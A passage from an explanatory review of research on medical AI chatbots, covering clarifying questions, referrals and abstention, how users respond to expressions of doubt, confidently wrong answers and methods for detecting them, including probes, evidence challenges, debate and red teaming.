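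Models became less accurate when they were simply told to ask questions as needed. Across versions of Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy was 11.3% lower in relative terms than when the models answered immediately from the same starting information. In most cases they asked no questions. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or requested details that the record did not contain. Removing GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, so it had obtained useful information but struggled to use it in the original conversation.

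The best version of the Expert decided whether to ask a question in a separate step. The model wrote its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times, and the software compared the average rating with a threshold. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on the MedQA cases.

| Information and method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Starting information, told to ask or answer | 42.2% |
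| Starting information, no questions allowed | 45.6% |
| Starting information, with the separate confidence step | 50.2% |
| Full record from the start | 55.8% |

Li and colleagues report an overall relative gain of 22.3% over simply telling the model to ask or answer. This closed about half of the performance gap between having only the starting information and having the full record. The reported gain comes from the best of several thresholds, so it may be slightly optimistic. Having the model write out its reasons mainly improved its questions and did little to improve its decisions about when to ask.

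Newer systems try to choose the most useful question. KnowGuard searches a graph of medical facts for it, while Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, calculate which question should reduce uncertainty the most. Their system lists possible diagnoses with probabilities, writes several candidate questions, and estimates how the probabilities would change with each reply. In simplified form:

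expected gain = H(now) − Σ P(reply) × H(after that reply)

H is entropy, as in semantic entropy, but calculated over diagnoses. If two diagnoses are equally likely, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. A question that would identify the correct diagnosis has an expected gain of 0.69, and one that would leave the probabilities unchanged has a gain of 0. MedClarify also treats closely related diagnoses as partly the same, so it favors questions that distinguish heart disease from lung disease over questions that distinguish two types of pneumonia.

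Wong and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3-70B on 469 cases. With all the main clinical details hidden, MedClarify was 5.7 points more accurate than a version that chose its questions without the calculation, and 26.9 points more accurate than answering immediately. Most of the gain therefore came from asking questions at all, which seems to contradict MediQ. One possible reason is that both versions that asked questions worked each reply into the patient's case description, similar to the rewriting that helped GPT-3.5. They averaged nine or ten questions per case, which could be too many for someone in pain.

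Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a model asks questions, because a model can guess the right answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) that a 30-billion-parameter model answered roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ cases correctly from the starting information alone. They instead measured whether a model had gathered enough information to determine the answer. The models they tested, including GPT-5, detected that information was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped asking too soon. In logic problems with two missing facts, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

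The order of questions also mattered when one finding determined which question to ask next, as it does in many medical decisions. A developer might therefore do better to handle a common request, such as the one about ibuprofen, with a fixed checklist that starts with emergency symptoms than to rely on the model to judge when it has asked enough.

### Choosing between a question and a referral

MediQ gave its Expert no way to hand over a case. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models three options: diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of information, or refer the case to a clinician. They showed the models 50 synthetic cases covering 49 conditions, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, which made 200 test situations. They did not tell the models how much evidence, if any, was hidden.

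If a model chose to ask, it saw a list of the hidden items and picked one. The software then added the answer from the case record, and the model had to diagnose or refer. The table shows the models' first choices. The last column covers only the 50 situations with all the evidence revealed.

| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Referred | Asked when nothing was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
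| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. In the most common disagreement, which occurred in 45 situations, Qwen asked while the other two diagnosed. Some of the differences may arise because the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models' reasoning settings at their defaults.

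Qwen asked for more information in half of the situations where the record had no more to provide. This may have been reasonable, because Qwen could not detect that the record was exhausted, and a real doctor might still have wanted a test. But patients also run out of answers, so a system that asks questions needs a limit on how many it asks and a rule for what to do when the patient doesn't know.

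Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen chose useful questions by comparing each item it picked with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its chosen item and 57.1% of the time after a random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of all situations after a chosen item and 38.1% after a random one. Of the diagnoses it made, 64.8% were correct after a chosen item and 66.7% after a random one. The chosen items seemed to make Qwen more likely to diagnose without making its diagnoses more reliable. The difference in how often it diagnosed was borderline (p = 0.052), and the researchers drew only one random item per situation.

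They also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain.

| Outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or refer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis | 52.5% | 39.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Abstained or referred | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| Asked when nothing was left | – | 12.5% |

With the extra options, Qwen made many fewer right diagnoses but only slightly fewer wrong ones, so the error rate among the diagnoses it made rose from 23% to 28%. When all the evidence had been revealed, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but in half of those situations Qwen asked unanswerable questions instead of making a diagnosis. When some evidence was still hidden, so asking could have helped, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28, though a difference that small may be due to chance.

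This is weak evidence against asking questions in general, because Qwen could ask only one, the cases were synthetic, and the comparison covered one model. The dataset also did not label which cases called for a referral, so it is unclear whether the 33.5% that Qwen referred were the ones that needed a clinician. Still, the results show that developers cannot assume a model will use a new option well, and should test it against plain abstention on the same cases.

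### How people respond to expressions of doubt

A partial answer helps only if readers take its warning into account, and small changes in wording can affect whether they do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For some participants, half of its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems".

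| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers with no expression of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Doubt in the first person | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Doubt in impersonal wording | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically significant difference compared with no expression of doubt. The researchers placed the phrases at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong so often that trusting it less made people more accurate. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same phrases could lead people to reject good advice. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as any other group, and almost all of them searched the internet for themselves.

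More detailed displays of uncertainty did not improve accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty scores for a whole answer, for each step of its reasoning, or for individual words with 192 people. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step reduced web searches from 34% to 25% of questions, perhaps because people treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The model produced the scores itself and may have been overconfident.

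General warnings may not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a fuller explanation of the risks of chatbots. The explanation lowered trust, especially when it was specific to health, but did not increase this confidence.

Asking questions can also make people check the response less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before responding. These people felt better understood and spent less time reviewing the response, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They also accepted 52% of the flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were most likely to miss errors in the parts of the task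 the assistant had asked about. The study did not involve health, but someone who has just answered three questions about their medicines could easily assume the system has checked all their medicines. The final answer should therefore list what the system considered and what it still does not know.

### What clinicians do with a referral

Errors that come without a warning can mislead even specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Flawed advice also misled physicians in the Qazi trial.

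Withholding a doubtful suggestion should prevent this, and simulations of referral usually assume that clinicians then perform as well as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For half the clinicians, the software replaced its wrong estimates with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows treatment decisions on the conditions that the AI got wrong, and on a few where the researchers withheld a correct estimate to imitate an imperfect filter.

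| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatment missed | Unneeded treatment given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates brought unneeded treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed in advance that the message expressed no opinion about the condition. Even so, some may have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions that had estimates. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

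A referral should therefore specify which questions remain unanswered. "Heart failure not assessed: please check" is harder to mistake for reassurance than a blank or a general message, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test such wording. The earlier trial with traffic-light ratings found that a visible warning can also help when the system shows its answer.

### Who takes the referral

Referrals take up staff time. If a service receives 1,000 questions a day and answers 70% of them, it refers the other 300 to staff. At four minutes each, those referrals take 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, a day. Answering one more percentage point of the questions would cut that by 40 minutes.

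Four minutes may also be too low, because the system answers the easy questions and refers the hard ones. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians rated cases slightly more difficult when the AI withheld an estimate than when they had no AI.

Asking follow-up questions can reduce this work. If they let the system answer 60 of the 300 questions itself, the staff need 16 hours instead of 20. But Qwen's results show that asking can also increase the work. Qwen left 31.5% of cases without a diagnosis when it had two options, and 46% when it had three. At those rates, 1,000 questions a day would take staff about 21 hours with two options and 31 with three.

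The daily total also doesn't show when questions arrive. If 60 of the 300 referrals come between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., they take only four hours of work, but someone has to be available for all eight. Otherwise a person with an urgent problem at midnight waits until morning, even though the service has enough staff for the daily total. A referral is safe only if someone will see it in time, so the system needs data on who is on duty and a procedure for when nobody responds.

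A consumer chatbot usually has no staff behind it, so when it writes "talk to your doctor", it is giving advice rather than making a referral. No doctor receives the case, and nobody checks whether the person followed the advice. This affects many people. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

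If the chatbot abstains at 2 a.m., when the doctor's office is closed, the person may just take the ibuprofen. This increases the harm from abstaining, which the threshold takes into account, but a doubtful answer about a dangerous drug is still unsafe. The chatbot can instead give the part of the answer that it can support and name a service that is open. It should first ask about numbness, trouble urinating and other emergency symptoms, and tell anyone who has them to go to an emergency department now. If the person has none of these but takes a blood thinner, it can advise against ibuprofen until a pharmacist or doctor has checked, give the number of an overnight nurse line, and list the symptoms that would need care before morning.

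## Errors that the model makes with full confidence

All of these responses depend on the confidence signal falling below the threshold. If a model has learned a falsehood as firmly as it has learned facts, the signal stays high and the system passes the wrong answer to the user.

### Why no threshold separates them

Suppose a chatbot puts 98% of its probability on "vitamin K", the correct answer, when someone asks which vitamin reverses the effect of warfarin. It also puts 98% on "50" when someone asks at what age women at average risk should start having mammograms, but that answer is out of date because the chatbot learned its screening advice from older pages.

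Agreement among samples, semantic entropy and the probability of the answer all depend on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, whatever those answers say. If P is that spread, each of these signals is a function of it:

confidence = f(P)

If the model also spreads the remaining 2% the same way on both questions, P is the same for both, and every such function gives both answers the same score. Any threshold therefore accepts or rejects both answers. The AUROC counts a tie as half, so it is 0.5 for a set of such pairs. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten would give a more precise estimate of P, but P would still be the same for both questions.

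Recalibration also can't distinguish right from wrong answers that have the same score, but it does show how much to trust these answers as a group. If 13% of the answers with a score of 98% are wrong on questions with known answers, the developer can lower that score to 87%. Under Chow's rule, the system should then give all of these answers if an error is four times as bad as abstaining (a threshold of 75%) and none of them if it is 20 times as bad (95%).

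Stated confidence and P(True) come from a further request to the model, so they need not tie exactly, but they rely on the same knowledge as the answer.

The argument depends on the two scores being equal. In practice they may differ slightly, and a signal that detects the difference will do better than chance. The argument also covers only the model's confidence in its answer. Even if the model has learned a truth and a falsehood equally well, the two could still differ in the reasons it gives, in its activations, or in how readily it changes its answer when shown opposing evidence.

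### How often confident answers are wrong

Recent models still make confident errors on standard medical exams. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of text. Their accuracy on the 1,273 MedQA test questions ranged from 68% to 89%. Answers given a probability of at least 90% were wrong 1.7% to 12.8% of the time, depending on the model. Each model gave the same answer in all three runs on at least 92% of the questions, so asking again would rarely have changed an answer. Some of the errors may be due to flawed questions, since the researchers flagged 108 that might depend on a missing image.

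The best of the text-generating models in that study reached 96.9% accuracy, but the researchers did not ask these models how confident they were. In the test described earlier, GPT-6 Sol was highly confident in most of its errors.

The pattern is similar outside medicine. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* gave models from six companies a test with buried evidence. The models stated a confidence above 80% for about half of their wrong answers under a provisional corrected scoring, and for a higher share under the original scoring.

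More capable models may make fewer errors overall but repeat a larger share of those that remain. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

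*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a similar contrast between models of about the same size on financial questions. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of three models, at 69.9%, and gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples on 19% of questions, which is nearly two thirds of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B was only 60.1% accurate, but it did so on just 5% of questions, about an eighth of its errors.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on graduate-level science questions, using 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate, but its answers to the same question matched more often. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A system that accepted answers with this level of agreement would have accepted about as many wrong answers as right ones. These questions are much harder than most that patients ask,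 so the 48% error rate does not apply to patients' questions.

### When the model has the right information

A model can make a confident error even when it has the information it needs. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. The table applies these categories to health questions and lists likely remedies, inferred from the kind of error.

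| | Low confidence | High confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has the information | Answers vary; more reasoning may bring out the right one | The model repeats an error, but may answer correctly if the question is worded differently |
| The model lacks the information | Guesses vary, so ordinary confidence signals can work | The model repeats a falsehood, and the correction has to come from outside |

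Only the bottom right cell is an unseen gap. The error in the cell above it does not come from a knowledge gap, although the patient sees the same confident, wrong answer.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that confident errors can occur despite knowledge. They used a three-step test on general-knowledge questions:

1. Ask the question six times, and keep it only if the model is right every time.
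2. Ask it again after an introduction that should not affect the answer, and keep the cases where the model is now wrong.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer, and count the error if it is above a threshold.

One introduction was a message from a child asking for help with a school project. The researchers set the certainty threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10% to 40% of the errors still scored above it. Three methods that abstain when certainty is low also failed to catch many of these errors.

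The second introduction described two students, Alice and Bob. It said that Alice was smarter, that Bob only needed to pass, and that guessing was better than leaving a blank. This introduction gives weaker evidence, because a model answering as Bob might get questions wrong by imitating a mediocre student. The child's message doesn't have this problem, and the two introductions produced many of the same confident errors. The overlap was 18% to 36%, depending on the model and dataset, when the researchers measured certainty by token probability, compared with 3% to 13% for random selections of errors.

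Training models to follow instructions seemed to make their certainty less useful. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 50%, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a certainty of at least 90%. Gemma-2-27B did no better than the 9-billion-parameter version.

Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded errors that come from false claims a model has learned as fact, such as the outdated mammogram age. Their results therefore show that a model can confidently give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one, but not how often a missing fact leads to equally confident errors.

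*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model is missing from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without that text.

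GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and still failed on 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited. A model could therefore store the right dose of an uncommon drug and still fail to recall it. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the fact appeared, but this gap largely disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice medical exams may therefore overstate what a model can recall when a patient asks an open-ended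 question.

Calderon and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the model may have expressed doubt in some of these failures. Their test of whether a model has stored a fact is still useful to a developer. For the mammogram question, the developer would give the model the 2024 guideline up to the recommended age and check whether it continues with "40". If it does, a better prompt or more reasoning might be enough, but if it continues with "50", the model probably needs the newer document.

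Sampling a model more times won't necessarily produce an answer it has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a case in which a model scored the correct answer above every wrong one, yet never produced it in 1,000 attempts. On average, for 7.2% of questions, the model ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones but was extremely unlikely to generate it.

### What the activations add

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing confidence signals could detect self-consistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models on two sets of questions. The researchers trained each probe on one set and tested it on the other.

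| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition, because the researchers selected errors that never vary. The result for the probes is more interesting, because they remained partly useful on errors that sampling cannot detect. Adding a probe on a second model's activations, which provides information from outside the first model, raised the range to 0.79–0.88.

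*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why activations contain only limited evidence of these errors. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago in training text. The same association produces a right answer when the sentence is about where he studied. Recalling a fact and following a misleading association may therefore look alike inside the model.

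To identify association errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They counted an error as an association error if blocking changed the model's probabilities more than it did on average for right answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were of this kind. The other errors depended much less on the name.

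Probes on LLaMA's activations separated right answers from association errors with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for other errors. When token probabilities were used instead of probes, the AUROC for association errors was 0.49.

Training the model to refuse also failed to catch most association errors. After training on the other kind of error, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to association errors. It refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish association errors from correct answers. When the researchers trained it on association errors directly, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to them.

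Association errors were most common for familiar subjects, making up about 29% of all errors on the most visited Wikipedia subjects and about 1% on the least visited. The mammogram error is plausibly an association error, because many pages link "mammogram" with "50". A developer who checks only rare diseases could miss it. But the experiment used short factual statements and two small models, and none of these studies tested whether medical errors follow the same pattern.

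### Challenging a unanimous answer

*Unanimously Wrong* uses medical questions to test the other two possibilities, the model's reasons and its response to opposing evidence. The researchers started with an existing system that samples eight answers, each with an explanation, from Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point and samples eight new answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds.

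Final agreement was almost no use as a confidence signal on MedQA (AUROC 0.51), because the system keeps going until the answers agree. After the first round, the prompt includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy". When the answers agreed was more informative. The error rate was 13.4% when all eight answers agreed at once and 58.2% when they first agreed in the fourth round.

Errors are difficult to detect when the model's first eight answers all agree, because there is no earlier disagreement to examine. The answers agreed immediately on 746 MedQA questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The error rate for unanimous answers was 17.7% on the medical questions in MMLU-Pro and 22.3% on MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA's expert-level questions, the first eight answers agreed 29% of the time, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

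The method, called ProbeGuard, applies two tests to these answers. The first checks whether the eight explanations support one another. A program extracts the concluding claim from each, and a small language model estimates the probability e that one claim implies another. For each pair, the program takes the lower of the two directions, then averages over all 28 pairs:

support = average of min(e_ij, e_ji)

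If claim 1 implies claim 2 with a probability of 0.9, but claim 2 implies claim 1 with a probability of only 0.4, the pair scores 0.4. The idea is that the model gives the same medical reason each time it repeats a right answer but invents a new one each time it repeats a wrong answer.

This test did only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.59 on MedQA and 0.61 on MMLU-Pro. One reason may be that common misconceptions come with widely shared justifications. In one of the study's examples, all eight explanations for a wrong answer relied on the same mistaken assumption.

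The second test challenges the answer:

1. The model writes two to four searches for evidence against the unanimous answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents with them.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The prompt tells it to re-examine the answer but to change it only if the evidence warrants this.
4. The system records the share of new answers that match the original. If the original no longer has a majority, the answer has *flipped*.

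Across the three main question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The researchers ran control conditions on MedQA to find what caused the flips. The table converts the published rates into numbers of answers, counting each flip as a reason to abstain. The last row is an estimate for the complete method, based on its average results at a target error rate of 15%.

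| Test on 746 unanimous answers | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Right answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge with evidence against the answer | 14 | 86 | 27 |
| Same evidence, neutral instruction | 12 | 88 | 23 |
| Challenge with unrelated documents | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Challenge without documents | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both tests combined, with a calibrated threshold | 63 | 37 | 270 |

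The controls show that the content of the documents caused most of the flips. Telling the model to doubt itself did not change any majority answers.

The model kept most of its wrong answers when challenged. If the system abstained only on answers that changed, the error rate among the rest would fall from 13.4% to 12.2%. It would withhold about two right answers for every wrong one, which is worthwhile if an error is more than about three times as harmful as an abstention.

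The complete method catches more wrong answers because it uses the exact share of answers that changed and the support among the explanations. It also withholds many more right answers. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would catch about 45 wrong answers, compared with 63 for the complete method. The remaining answers still have an error rate of 9.0%, which is too high for a question like the child's painkiller dose.

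Combining the two tests gave an AUROC of 0.69 on both MedQA and MMLU-Pro. Among the unanimous answers, the average token probability of the model's text did almost as well (0.68) and required no extra searches or answers. So the model's confidence varied even when all eight answers matched, and it was lower for some of the errors. Adding token probability to the two tests raised the AUROC to 0.73. But across all MedQA questions, including those where the answers initially disagreed, token probability was worse than chance (0.40). A developer could therefore use it only after separating the unanimous answers from the others.

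ProbeGuard makes this separation when it sets its thresholds with Learn-then-Test:

- For answers that are unanimous at once, it uses the two tests.
- For answers that become unanimous after disagreement, it uses the average level of agreement over all rounds.
- If the answers never become unanimous, it always abstains.

When the researchers tried a single threshold for all questions, the procedure approved none at any target error rate from 5% to 20%. It also approved nothing when they pooled the unanimous answers from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, because the two sets had different error rates.

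### Which errors the challenge can reach

In one example from *Unanimously Wrong*, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in the hospital with a stroke. All eight of the model's answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospitals. The model then wrote searches about pneumonia acquired in the hospital, including one that named *Staphylococcus aureus*. After reading the documents, it changed all eight answers to *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct.

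The model had named the right organism in its own search before it retrieved anything, so this looks like an error despite knowledge, in which the model overlooked the significance of the hospital stay. A true knowledge gap would be harder to find this way, because the model itself has to decide what to search for. If it has never learned that clarithromycin affects simvastatin, it may not search for muscle damage, although a general search for interactions between the two drugs could still find the warning. The study did not report how often the challenge worked for each kind of error.

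The library must also contain the evidence. If it has only the old mammogram guideline, a search for evidence against "50" may find nothing. If the model has learned the new age but the library is out of date, the challenge could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The flip rate also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 28.3% of its correct unanimous answers and 54.2% of its wrong ones, so a flip from that model is weaker evidence of an error than the high number of errors caught suggests. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. It changed 15.4% of the wrong answers and 3.7% of the correct ones.

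All three models have about 8 billion parameters. Larger models may write better searches, or they may argue more effectively for a wrong answer. The questions were multiple choice, so the model had a short list of alternatives to investigate, which a patient's question does not provide. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer. This may be acceptable for a written consultation but is slow for a chat.

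### How debate hides disagreement

Comparing explanations works best if the models write them independently. In a debate, models read one another's answers before answering again, and Nguyen and colleagues found that this makes agreement a weaker signal. Debate can also affect the reasons behind the answers.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three models that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. The recommendation is right, but their explanations conflict. In the first, which is correct, the drug blocks a receptor that slows the heart. In the second it stimulates a different receptor, and in the third it blocks an enzyme. Counting votes shows complete agreement, even though two of the explanations are wrong.

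To measure this, the researchers ran a one-round debate among three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on MedQA and on MedThink-Bench, a set of medical reasoning questions. They split each explanation into steps and compared the steps of copies that chose the same answer.

| | MedQA, before → after debate | MedThink-Bench, before → after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched steps that contradicted each other | 10.4% → 3.5% | 14.4% → 5.4% |
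| Similarity of the explanations (maximum 1) | 0.801 → 0.787 | 0.801 → 0.769 |

Wang and Yang interpret this as apparent agreement that hides diverging reasons, but their evidence for the agreement is weaker than their evidence for the divergence. After the debate, they could not compare explanations on about 15% of questions, because no two models chose the same answer. These questions were probably harder, and leaving them out makes contradictions look rarer. Under a deliberately extreme assumption about the missing questions, contradictions were no longer rarer than among independent answers. The finding that debate did not bring the explanations closer together was more robust, although the combined measure of alignment hardly changed on MedQA. The decline was clearer on MedThink-Bench, and a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B found a larger decline.

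In a stricter debate format, each model had to name the medical fact behind each claim and state whether it agreed with specific claims from the others. The similarity of their explanations on MedQA rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during the debate. Contradictions remained visible in 9.8% of matched steps, compared with 3.5% after an ordinary debate, which leaves more of them for a later check to examine. But a shared format makes texts more alike, and similar explanations can all be wrong. If three models had learned the old mammogram guideline, each could cite it and agree with the others.

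Debate can quickly remove disagreement among judges. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts, and they agreed unanimously on only 25% of the candidates. Each judge then read the other six verdicts with a short extract of the reasoning behind each. After this one round, almost no disagreement remained. Substituting a verifier's vote could change a few outcomes before the debate but none after it.

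Nguyen and colleagues' advice to rely on the votes cast before discussion therefore applies to the explanations too. In the atropine example, a reviewer could find the conflict between the original explanations by reading them, but would have no reason to look further after seeing only the final vote.

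## Searching for unseen gaps from outside the model

People can find confident errors that a model's own signals miss by writing questions the model is likely to get wrong, testing it on particular groups of patients, or checking a random sample of its answers.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Machine learning researchers call a model's high-confidence errors *unknown unknowns* and its low-confidence errors *known unknowns*. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find unknown unknowns in software that detects hate speech on web pages.

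They explained why routine inspection is inefficient. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the software correctly classifies 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the software misses about one of them. An inspector therefore has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

Attenberg and colleagues first offered online workers the same bonus for any error the software had made. The workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then asked specifically for hate speech that the software had passed as harmless. The payment rose with the software's confidence, up to 50 cents per page.

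The software was wrong about 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in an ordinary inspection that sampled evenly across confidence levels. It had assigned 100% confidence to a quarter of the errors that workers found. Workers did better partly because they saw the software's verdict before they submitted a page.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used an algorithm to guide the search. In their example, a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. It will probably mislabel other white dogs too, so one error shows where to look for more. Their method works as follows:

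1. Collect the cases that the model classified with high confidence.
2. Group cases that have similar features and similar confidence.
3. Have an expert check one case from each group.
4. Check further cases from whichever group has the highest score, updating the scores after each check, until the budget runs out.

The score is:

score = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

Each check earns a reward of 1 if it finds an error and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the expert's time. Groups that the expert has rarely checked get a larger bonus, so the search doesn't settle too early on one group.

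For a health chatbot, one group might contain confident answers about when to start cancer screening. An expert who found the outdated mammogram age would then check other answers in the group, such as the starting age for colorectal screening, which the US task force lowered from 50 to 45 in 2021. But the method works only if errors cluster and the groups capture what those errors have in common. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, it does no better than a blind search.

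Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models outside medicine. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person checks whether individual errors belong to a suspected group. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates the search and clusters the failures it finds.

### Red teaming in medicine

*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model fail. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, who wrote 376 prompts. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the responses from four versions of ChatGPT to be inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors.

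In one case, a user asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on September 1. GPT-3.5 wrote that it would add 280 days but added only 91 and gave November 30. The correct date is in early June.

The participants were trying to provoke failures, so the 20.1% figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The researchers sorted the failures by type, not by the model's confidence, so it is unclear how many were unknown unknowns.

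Their most useful result for a developer is that, of the 279 prompts GPT-3.5 responded to appropriately, at least one newer version failed on 81 (29%). Each version answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Even so, a developer should repeat the whole search when the model changes, including the questions that the old model handled well.

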